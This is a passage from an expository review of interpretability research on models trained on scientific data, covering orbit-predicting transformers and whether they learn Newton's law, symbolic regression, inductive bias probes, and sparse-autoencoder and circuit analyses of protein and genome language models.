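This work makes the arithmetic rules more believable. Nikankin and colleagues had also compared what activates a neuron with what it contributes, and they too found many neurons that each had a small effect. The results of their removal tests would hold even if superposition were common, because the tests measured what the neurons do for arithmetic. The tests don't show whether the neuron for results between 150 and 180 does anything else, since the team recorded its activity only on arithmetic problems.

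Labeling every neuron correctly might not reveal how a model adds, because the helix is a pattern across many neurons. The labels "ends in 8", "is even" and "is between 150 and 180" do not show that there is a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the circles by looking at how the activations as a whole changed from one number to the next.

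## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

Physicists have known what causes planetary orbits since Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, so orbits are a good test of whether a model that predicts a phenomenon also represents its cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that a network they trained to predict orbits did not get from a description of the motion, like Kepler's, to a force like Newton's. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued that this failure came partly from the way the network received its data.

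### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences. The model had 109 million weights. Each sequence described a different solar system with one to ten planets, listing the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. The interval was a week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse.

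The network takes tokens as input, so the team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The bins span 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and each is about two million kilometres wide. The network then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does with words.

Researchers often score such predictions with R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

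R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On new solar systems, the transformer scored above 0.9999. But planets usually move little between observations, so repeating a planet's last position would also score above 0.99. Comparing the transformer's error with the error from this simple method gives better evidence of its accuracy. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

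### Asking the model for forces

The team tested whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of new examples) to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. They used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. If the network already represented forces, or the quantities behind them, a few examples should have been enough to connect them to the new output. But its predictions for the other points were poor.

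A very simple comparison method worked well, which showed that the task was feasible. The team calls this method an oracle because it receives the true state of the system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). For each new point, it finds the two labelled points with the most similar states and predicts from their forces.

Next, the team fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that would summarise its predictions. Symbolic regression is a standard way of finding laws from data. It searches for both the formula and its constants, whereas ordinary curve fitting only adjusts the constants in a formula chosen beforehand.

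*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, the program the team used. PySR stores a formula as a tree, with operations where the branches meet and variables or numbers at the ends. For example, (m₁ × m₂) / (r × r) has seven parts: three operations and four variables, counting r twice. The program starts with thousands of small random formulas. It repeatedly picks a few of them, usually chooses the one that fits best, copies it with a random change, and discards the oldest formula to make room. A change might turn a plus sign into a multiplication sign, and sometimes two formulas swap branches. Every so often, the program simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants.

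A long enough formula can fit almost any data, so PySR keeps the best formula of each length and looks for the point where a little extra length greatly reduces the error. Posner and colleagues stress that many equations fit the same data and that the method chooses between them by preferring simple ones.

When Vafa and colleagues ran the search on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They ran it five times on the transformer's predictions, with a different sample of points each time, and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five don't contain the distance, and none contains both masses.

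The team concludes that the transformer behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. If no short formula fits all those predictions, the search will return whichever formula happens to fit each sample. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but not that the transformer contains five laws. Researchers have identified individual rules inside networks for arithmetic, but the team did not do so for this transformer.

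The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but the path of a light planet hardly does, so nobody could work out its mass from its positions alone. This might also make the test seem unfair, but the team dealt with it fairly well. In the first test, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of mass. In the second, they supplied the true force at two points on every test orbit, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, both of which visibly move. It did about as badly, and in the best formula the force fell exponentially with distance.

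### The inductive bias probe

A model might fail on forces for some reason specific to them, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine the answer to every other case, so anything that learns from them must fill the gaps, and its inductive bias is the way it tends to do so. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's mechanics will expect two planets with the same masses, positions and velocities to behave alike, even if they reached that state along different paths. The probe fits a model to many small invented datasets and checks which inputs it treats alike.

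It is simplest when there are only a few possible states and every answer is 0 or 1. The team invents a dataset by giving each state a random label, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on some labelled inputs, and records its answers for other inputs. After many such datasets, they compute two scores:

R = the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer,

D = 1 − the share of different-state pairs that get the same answer.

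R measures whether the model respects the states, and D whether it distinguishes them. Suppose that games A and B reach the same board by playing the same moves in a different order, while C and D both reach a second board. There are four ways to label the two boards, and a model might give these answers:

| Labels in the training examples | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First board 0, second board 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
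| First board 0, second board 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First board 1, second board 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First board 1, second board 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two same-state pairs, A with B and C with D. They agree in seven of eight cases, so R = 0.875. Each row also has four different-state pairs, which agree in 10 of 16 cases, so D = 0.375. A perfect model would get R = 1 but only D = 0.5, because the two boards have the same label in half of the datasets. The team therefore rescales the scores so that 1 is perfect. Both scores are needed because a model that always answered 0 would get a perfect R but a D of zero.

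For orbits, the state is a list of continuous quantities, and two states are almost never identical. The team made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Each dataset used a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state as the answer. They then compared the transformer's answers on pairs of inputs with those of an oracle that received the state. When the oracle gave two inputs similar answers, the transformer should have done so too. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

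The probe tests a model's behaviour rather than its activations, so it avoids the problem that a network may contain information that does not affect its answers. Its main weakness, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers have to specify the states in advance. A poor score shows that a model does not group inputs by those states, but not how it does group them.

### Enough of an Othello board to find a legal move

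The team made more progress on that question with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The team trained several types of network on 20 million games, each recorded only as a list of moves. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time, which suggests that it keeps track of the board.

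The same transformer scored 0.70 on the probe for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer of the same design that was not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to play did not bring the transformer closer to treating games according to their boards.

Two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating such boards alike, so they split the second score to test this. The transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, and the other four types of network showed the same pattern. The team also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. Even when a reconstruction contained errors, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

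That is a reasonable result of training that rewarded them only for predicting the next move. They had still learned a fair amount about the board. When the team fine-tuned the transformer to say which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not been trained on any games. The team reports that networks with better probe scores generally do better on such tasks, but here the network with worse scores did better. The scores also depend on the settings. With 500 examples per dataset instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose to 0.85 and its score for respecting them fell to 0.58.

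### How the coordinates went in

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the orbit failure inside the trained network, which Vafa and colleagues had made public. Newton's law depends on distance, which a network cannot compute without representing the positions of the bodies. Cutting the coordinates into bins makes those positions harder to learn. The network represents each bin by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. At first, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

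To see how well it had done so, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which is the simplest kind of probe. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The team chose the weights that brought these sums as close as possible to the true coordinates, by minimising

Σ (embedding of bin i · weights − coordinate of bin i)²,

where the dot stands for the multiplying and adding. The best weights gave an R² of about 0.86. With the bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. In this map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points.

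The network must still have had some usable record of which bins are close together, because it predicted positions very precisely. Liu and colleagues accept that this record could have a form that a linear probe misses. But a record in that form would make a simple law of distance harder to learn.

The team then studied the effect of the bins on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the map followed

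1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and making up for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer bins give a better map but less precise positions. Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, but this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when the network predicts many steps from its own output, until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off to infinity. They solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set they tried.

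### Ellipses or forces

These repairs were not enough to produce Newton's law. The network's internal representation depended on its context, the number of earlier positions it could use. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and fitted linear probes to the networks' activations. They used some probes to test for the strength and direction of the force, and others to test for the shape of the orbit, described by the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and an arrow that points towards the planet's closest approach to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits.

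| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why two positions should lead to forces. If the time between observations, Δt, is small, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is how far gravity pulls the planet off that line. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something very close to this term. If it is given 100 positions, they cover at least one full orbit, so the network can instead work out the ellipse and follow it.

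The networks with longer contexts also predicted better, even though those with short contexts are closer to Newton's law, because a longer context reduces the effect of noise. If the current position is wrong by 0.01, the formula doubles that error at the next step and triples it at the one after. If gravity didn't alter the drift, the error would be about 0.5 after 50 steps. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of their errors. Training only for accurate prediction will therefore favour the ellipse if the network has enough context to fit one.

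### Whether fitting ellipses is a heuristic

Liu and colleagues seem too harsh when they call the ellipse-fitting network a curve-fitter that effectively memorises the training data. The network predicts orbits that were not in that data. Much as Kepler did, it has found a compact description, replacing 100 positions with a handful of quantities. It also isn't a heuristic in the ordinary sense, because an ellipse is exactly right for every orbit of a single planet around a single star.

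If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, the network with a context of 100 should make wrong predictions for some time, because most of those 100 positions would belong to the old ellipse. The network with a context of two should recover almost at once, because the force at each point is the same as before. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks like the second would cope better with unfamiliar situations in general, but their comparison covers only ordinary orbits.

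Both networks would fail if the star's mass changed. The team fixed the product of G and the star's mass at 1 in its simulations, so every star pulls equally strongly at a given distance. Two positions are enough to calculate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not the mass of its star. The network has therefore learned how one star's pull varies with distance and direction, but not how it depends on mass, so calling it Newtonian is a slight overstatement.

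### What the reply leaves open

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the original problem by using only one interval between observations. The simplification matters because a planet at 0.3 AU from a star like the Sun completes about three orbits in six months, which makes the two-position formula useless for it. The sequences in the original study also had stars of different masses and up to ten planets, so a context of two could not have worked on them. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose network can learn forces from such data.

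The team's other main reservation is that it found forces and ellipses with its probes because it knew what to look for, whereas a scientist studying a new phenomenon would not. Researchers can miss even a known quantity if they look for it in the wrong form. Vafa and colleagues mention an example from Othello, in which probes gave different results depending on whether researchers described the discs by colour or by whose turn it was.

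Probes also don't show that a network uses the information they find. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They gave a controller perfect information about the current state but added noise to its predictions of the next one. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, with an R² of 1, while the controller's performance fell. Showing that the orbit network uses the force would require intervening on its activations. Fine-tuning the network on a few forces, as in the original test, would also be worthwhile.

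### A network with some of Newton's laws built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already recovered the law of gravity from real observations in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), by giving a network more to start with. They trained it on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), with positions half an hour apart, and kept the next three years for testing.

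The model is a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a connection. For each pair, a small neural network takes the separation between the bodies and computes a vector. The model then applies two of Newton's laws of motion: the two bodies in a pair get equal and opposite vectors, and each body's acceleration is the sum of its vectors divided by a number specific to that body. Training adjusts these numbers along with the neural network's weights. Because the calculation uses them this way, the vectors must act as forces and the numbers as masses.

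The team did not give the network the masses or specify how the force depends on distance. The network's mass estimates were off by about 9.1% on average, and its predicted orbits drifted from the real ones after several months. The team then ran PySR on 500 of the network's forces. Of more than 100 million formulas, Newton's law had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. When the team replaced the small neural network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. With these new estimates, the formula predicted the orbits better than the network had, and as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

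The masses of Mercury and Venus remained hard to estimate because the planets have no moons and barely affect anything else in the data. The same limit complicates the transformer's force test.

Lemos and colleagues say that the result depended on what they built in, including Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that space has no preferred direction. Because the concept of force was already built in, the network had to learn only one missing function, and symbolic regression then had only a few variables to consider. An earlier study, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), had shown on simulated data that graph networks can learn true forces, up to a simple rescaling and mixing of their components, if the design limits how much information passes between bodies.

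Kepler's description can also lead to Newton's law if the concept of acceleration is added. A body moving in a circle of radius R with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²R/T². Kepler's third law gives T² = 4π²R³/GM. Substituting this for T² gives an acceleration of GM/R², which is Newton's law. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a program that finds the two formulas by symbolic regression and then combines them in this way. The ellipse-fitting transformer has much of what this derivation requires, but its training does not reward it for completing the last step.

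### Whether explanation has to start in training

Posner and colleagues consider the original orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that the main obstacle is often that the model contains no mechanism to find, and that explanatory structure "must be encouraged during the learning process itself". They propose models that build a library of reusable mechanisms, with training that favours a small library and applies the same mechanisms to many systems.

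The orbit experiments support much of this. The network with the most freedom and the most data did not learn forces, while a graph network with some physics built in did. The effect of context is even better evidence, because it shows that accurate prediction can lead a network away from the mechanism. Liu and colleagues got a network to learn forces only by withholding information that would have improved its predictions. They gave it two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs two, though they describe this restriction as a minimal and general assumption that the future depends on the recent past.

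The orbit work provides exceptions to Posner and colleagues' warning that interpretability is about the model, not the world. Planets move on ellipses, and a probe found the dimensions of those ellipses in a network trained only on positions. Probes also showed that a network's map of space was poor, which led the team to a better design. In the work on the real solar system, researchers found Newton's law by analysing a trained network. Posner and colleagues are right, though, that a model often needs help during training to learn such a law.

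It is less certain how much such physical guidance helps. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of almost the original size, again with 7,000 bins, and added physical guidance in several forms. In one version, the network also had to output each planet's angular momentum, whose conservation explains Kepler's law of equal areas. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of the predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², and the error fell in every run. The average error was much higher with a similar extra task that involved no conserved quantity, but the angular momentum version did better than that task in only three of the five runs.

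The effect on forces was smaller. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 25 forces per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means a right angle. The plain transformer scored 0.34. The best version scored 0.54, equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees. It measured positions relative to the star and had an extra training signal about how each planet's representation changes over time. When the star's mass was doubled, their scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These figures come from a single training run, and the angular momentum version's results on forces were mixed. Physical guidance can evidently make a network much better at predicting orbits without making it good at predicting the forces that cause them.

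Posner and colleagues concede that no existing system does everything they propose, and that larger predictive models might acquire explanatory structure without special help. A test of language models offers some evidence on the second point. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of mid-2025 the positions of planets in five simulated solar systems and ten force values for each system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor, even though such models can state Newton's law.

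Newer models do much better on a related task. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took formulas from 118 current research problems, added new terms, and hid the altered laws in simulators. The models had to choose their own experiments and work out the law. Recovering only the published formula scored 0.5, recovering most of the new terms as well scored 0.75, and recovering the complete law scored 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 averaged 0.72, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.58. This is progress towards finding laws without a design based on mechanisms. But these models were trained on a lot of scientific text and can run curve-fitting programs, so their success does not show that a network would find such laws from raw observations alone.

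The same study shows that a good fit is a poor guide to whether a model has found the right law. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist. Across the 118 problems, the fit of GPT-6's formulas to the real data was almost uncorrelated with how much of the hidden law the model recovered.

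## Protein and genome language models: finding biological features inside the network

In the work on arithmetic and orbits, researchers knew the correct method or law before they looked for it in a network. For proteins, nobody has a complete list of what a model might learn. But biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of individual proteins do, and researchers can compare those records with what they find inside a network.

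A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter, so a language model can learn from proteins much as it learns from text. The most studied protein model is ESM-2, which Meta released in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion weights. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that training hides about 15% of a protein's amino acids and the network predicts them from the rest. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA, instead predicts the next letter of DNA. According to *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, it has 40 billion weights and was trained on more than nine trillion DNA letters.

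Neither model learned from labels describing what a stretch of sequence does. Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database, has many such labels, such as those marking where a protein binds other molecules or where its chain forms a helix. If something inside ESM-2 closely matches these labels, the network must have learned the pattern from the sequences alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

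The smallest ESM-2 has six layers and represents each amino acid at each layer with 320 activations. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to rewrite these activations as combinations of a few features chosen from 10,240 per layer.

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in the activations x:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a bias and the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

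x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the pattern of activations that belongs to feature i, and c is a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = average of (x − x′)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature strength, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

In an invented example, x is (3, 4) and three features have the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same patterns as weights, with biases of −4, −5 and −0.1, and c is zero. The first two features are inactive because their totals, 3 − 4 and 4 − 5, are both −1. The third has a strength of 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.1 = 4.9. The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), with an average squared error of 0.005. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.49 and the loss is 0.495. Using the first two features at strengths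 3 and 4 would rebuild x perfectly, but the loss would be 0.7, so training favours the single feature. Training also leaves that feature slightly too weak, because the exact strength of 5 would give a higher loss of 0.5.

This calculation uses no biological information, so researchers have to check separately whether the sparse description is also meaningful, as they hope. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer on five million proteins and, for each layer, kept the one whose features best matched known biology. They also put the rebuilt activations back into ESM-2 to test how well it still predicted hidden amino acids. Every layer scored above 98% on a scale where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros and 100% means leaving them unchanged. The scale is lenient, though, because setting a whole layer to zero damages the predictions so much.

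### Matching features to known biology

Simon and Zou compared each feature with 433 kinds of Swiss-Prot label. They treated a feature as active wherever its strength passed a threshold, and calculated

precision = (active amino acids with the label) / (all active amino acids),

recall = (labelled regions with at least one active amino acid) / (all labelled regions),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

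Counting recall by region rather than by amino acid can greatly raise a feature's F1 score. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but if recall were counted by amino acid, its recall would be 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Counted by region, its recall and F1 are both 1, because it found all 45 domains in the test set. A feature can therefore score high by marking two telltale positions in a domain rather than the whole domain.

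In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label with an F1 above 0.5 in one set of 25,000 proteins and again in another. The matches covered up to 143 kinds of label. At most 46 of the 320 original activations had a match, and these covered 15 kinds. A version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights yielded no features for biological concepts. Simon and Zou conclude that protein models store most concepts in superposition.

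The gap is smaller than those counts suggest, because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has activations. The share with a match rises only from 14% to 25%. The wider range of labels is more impressive. However, the 320 activations are the running list that each layer adds to, while the debate about language models involved the neurons inside the MLPs. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features with both the running-list activations and the MLP neurons in two sizes of ESM-2. The features scored better than the MLP neurons on signals that direct proteins to parts of the cell, but worse on structural labels such as helices and on the active sites of enzymes.

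Sometimes the network appears to be wrong because the database used to check it is incomplete. One feature is active on the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. It was also strongly active in a protein that has no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein.

A feature may also match a biological label for a less interesting reason than the label suggests. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* tested whether four models, including ESM-2, separate protein families by their motifs. When the researchers shuffled each protein's amino acids, the families remained about as distinct as before, so the models may have been separating them largely by how much of each amino acid they contain. Features that pick out exact sites are less prone to this problem, but even they could be responding to something that merely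 accompanies a binding site. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

### What researchers found in Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports features inside the model for several kinds of biological structure. Some mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep in its RNA copy, and introns, the parts they cut out. Others mark sites where proteins attach to control a gene, and others mark prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Evo 2 also has features for structural elements of proteins, even though it was trained only on DNA.

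The autoencoder worked on layer 26 and kept features sparse differently, by retaining only the strongest ones instead of penalising strength. To label the features, the Evo 2 team started from a concept and searched for features that fit it, as Mukherjee explains in a blog post. Researchers usually work in the other direction. The team's approach finds known biology efficiently, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

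A separate study, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Evo 2's sparse autoencoder features with labels for the human genome. The features were easier to interpret than the raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations. All of this evidence consists of matches between features and labels. When Evo 2 was released, Goodfire, which worked on interpreting the model, described experiments on steering the features as preliminary.

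### Changing a feature to see what happens

Simon and Zou steered a few of their ESM-2 features. They chose collagen because it has a simple pattern, with glycine at every third position. They gave ESM-2 a seven-letter sequence with glycine second and a hidden amino acid fifth. Then they strengthened three features for the collagen pattern at the visible glycine, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. The model became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

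That is good evidence that the three features represent a repeat and that ESM-2 can use them. But it covers only a few short sequences, and Simon and Zou did not steer the features for binding sites or enzymes, so those thousands of features are known only to match biological annotations.

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups of features. The team applied the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used on Claude to the smallest ESM-2 model, keeping the attention heads' outputs fixed. Recognising protein families from ESM-2's activations gave an average F1 of 0.92, while using circuits of about 150 features, less than 1% of the total, gave 0.73. In the circuit for kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other proteins, individual features corresponded to the site that binds the fuel molecule ATP and to a motif that takes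 part in the reaction.

The team then amplified features in these circuits to design proteins with up to five mutations. The designs usually scored better than those from a simpler transcoder, but the scores came from another network, which the team had trained on laboratory measurements of existing mutants. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) shows that steering can push ESM-2's activations into a region that random amino acid sequences also occupy, while a scoring network still gives high scores. Finding out whether the team's designs work would therefore require measuring the new proteins themselves.

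### How ESM-2 predicts contacts

Two amino acids far apart in a protein's chain may touch once it folds. If a mutation changes one of them, a change in the other may restore the fit, so the two tend to evolve together. Biologists have long used this coevolution to predict contacts by aligning many related sequences. AlphaFold 2 takes such an alignment as input, but ESMFold, a structure predictor built on the protein language model ESM-2, needs only one sequence. Some researchers therefore wondered whether protein language models had learned the physics of folding.

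Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, concluded that ESM-2 had not learned the physics of protein folding. The model's accuracy depends on how many relatives of a protein were in its training data, whereas the physics is the same for a protein with no relatives. The team also tested 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded region because the cell cut and joined the gene's RNA copy differently. For a variant of myoglobin missing two helices, ESMFold predicted almost the same shape as in the full protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. That shape would expose water-repelling amino acids where the helices used to be, so the real variant probably unfolds or takes another form. AlphaFold 2 made the same apparent error. Nobody has measured the variants'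 real shapes, so some doubt remains about this part of the argument.

To see what ESM-2 uses instead, the team developed a method called the categorical Jacobian. They changed each position i in a protein to each amino acid a, and recorded how the score (logit) for each amino acid b at each position j changed:

J(i, a, j, b) = logit of b at j after the change − logit of b at j before it.

A protein of 256 amino acids requires 256 × 20 = 5,120 altered sequences. For each pair of positions, the team squared the 400 values of J, added them up and took the square root. They then corrected for positions that affect predictions throughout the protein, and took the pairs with the highest scores as the predicted contacts. About 80% of the top predictions for contacts between positions far apart in the sequence were correct, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model of coevolution. Because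 the method works by changing the input, it shows what ESM-2's predictions depend on.

ESM-2 might store separate coevolution statistics for each whole protein family, or for pairs of short motifs that many families share. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein except for two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded structure, then gradually revealed more. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments restored the predicted contact two to three times as effectively as revealing the same number at random. The contact often appeared suddenly. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 fully predicted a contact between two helices when 14 neighbours were visible on each side, but did not predict it with 13. For most segment pairs whose contact recovered at all, a single extra amino acid accounted for more than half of the recovery.

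A rough calculation also favours motifs. With about 20,000 families, 256 positions per protein and 400 amino acid combinations for each pair of positions, storing every pair once would take

20,000 × (256 × 255 / 2) × 400 ≈ 261 billion numbers.

If each position has only four contacts, the total falls to 20,000 × (256 × 4 / 2) × 400 ≈ 4 billion. ESM-2 improves little beyond about three billion weights. The closeness of the two figures is suggestive, but a network doesn't have to use one weight for each stored number.

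Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough visible stretch might let ESM-2 recognise the whole protein. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (2025), found signs of this inside the 650-million-weight version. They used sparse autoencoders from another group to study two proteins in which contact recovery jumped suddenly as more of the sequence was revealed. In one, an enzyme called MetXA, revealing two more amino acids raised the recovery of a contact from 0.02 to 0.58. The team then replaced feature strengths in the run with the longer visible stretch with those from the run with the shorter one. Recovery stayed at 70% of its original level when they left 0.022% of the combinations of feature and position unchanged.

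In MetXA, 10 of the 30 combinations that mattered in layer 4 involved features for short motifs, such as an isoleucine two places further on. Some of those in layers 8 and 12 involved features for whole types of protein domain, and Nainani and colleagues could not readily assign a role to the rest. Patching the motif features changed the domain features in ways that weakened the predicted contact. So ESM-2 seems to use motifs partly to recognise a family, which is closer to the whole-family hypothesis than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion suggests. However, in layer 8, removing features for other families, such as transketolases, did about four times as much harm as removing those for MetXA's own. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the network cross-checks related folds, but the labels may also be too narrow. The autoencoders also miss part of the computation. At layer 8 in the second protein,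 the activations they could not reproduce were enough to keep almost all of the required performance.

### Circuits for methionine and for repeats

Cells start nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, though they often remove it later. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced how the smallest ESM-2 model predicts this methionine. They hid the first amino acid in 500 proteins that begin with a different amino acid, and the model still usually predicted methionine. It did the same for shuffled proteins and random strings.

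An attention head in the last layer copies a signal favouring methionine from a marker at the start of the sequence. Earlier heads supply the information that the hidden amino acid comes first. Other circuits favour whatever the surrounding sequence suggests, and the strongest signal determines the prediction. For example, when a chain of alanines follows the hidden position, the model favours alanine over methionine once the chain reaches nine or ten. When the researchers kept only the methionine circuit, it predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside proteins, where the full model never did. The circuit is clearly a heuristic that is right about the average protein but fails for those that differ, and the model's confidence does not indicate when it fails.

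Other predictions use more of the sequence. Many proteins contain a stretch that appears twice, sometimes with mutations. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studies how two newer models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in an amino acid hidden in one copy. Both were right more than 99% of the time when the copies were identical, including in random sequences that no training set could have contained, and about 79% when the copies differed. Attention heads in the middle layers find the matching position in the other copy and copy its amino acid, similar to how language models repeat text. The circuit for mutated copies also includes neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which often replace one another in evolution. About 17% of ESM-3's attention heads and MLPs were enough to keep 85% of its performance.

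### Heuristic, memorisation or knowledge of evolution

Memorisation explains only some of these results. ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, as a model that had memorised them would. But a model that only looked up whole proteins would not be so sensitive to the neighbours of two segments, and copying a repeat from a random sequence requires a general procedure. To predict contacts, ESM-2 seems to store reusable fragments, which is a form of compression.

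The stored statistics are a heuristic for predicting shape, though a very good one. Contacts cause coevolution because natural selection tends to remove proteins that no longer fold. ESM-2 infers contacts from that coevolution, which is reliable for proteins that selection has kept, but the myoglobin variant is not one of them. Its remaining motifs still suggest the old contacts, even though the helices that helped hold the structure together are gone. A model of the forces between atoms would have to account for the missing helices.

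ESM-2 contains a great deal of information about what evolution has kept, including which amino acids can replace which. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* distinguishes this from working out how a set of proteins are related, which would require some account of their history. The evidence suggests that ESM-2 has learned many of the consequences of evolution and folding without learning either process.

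### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

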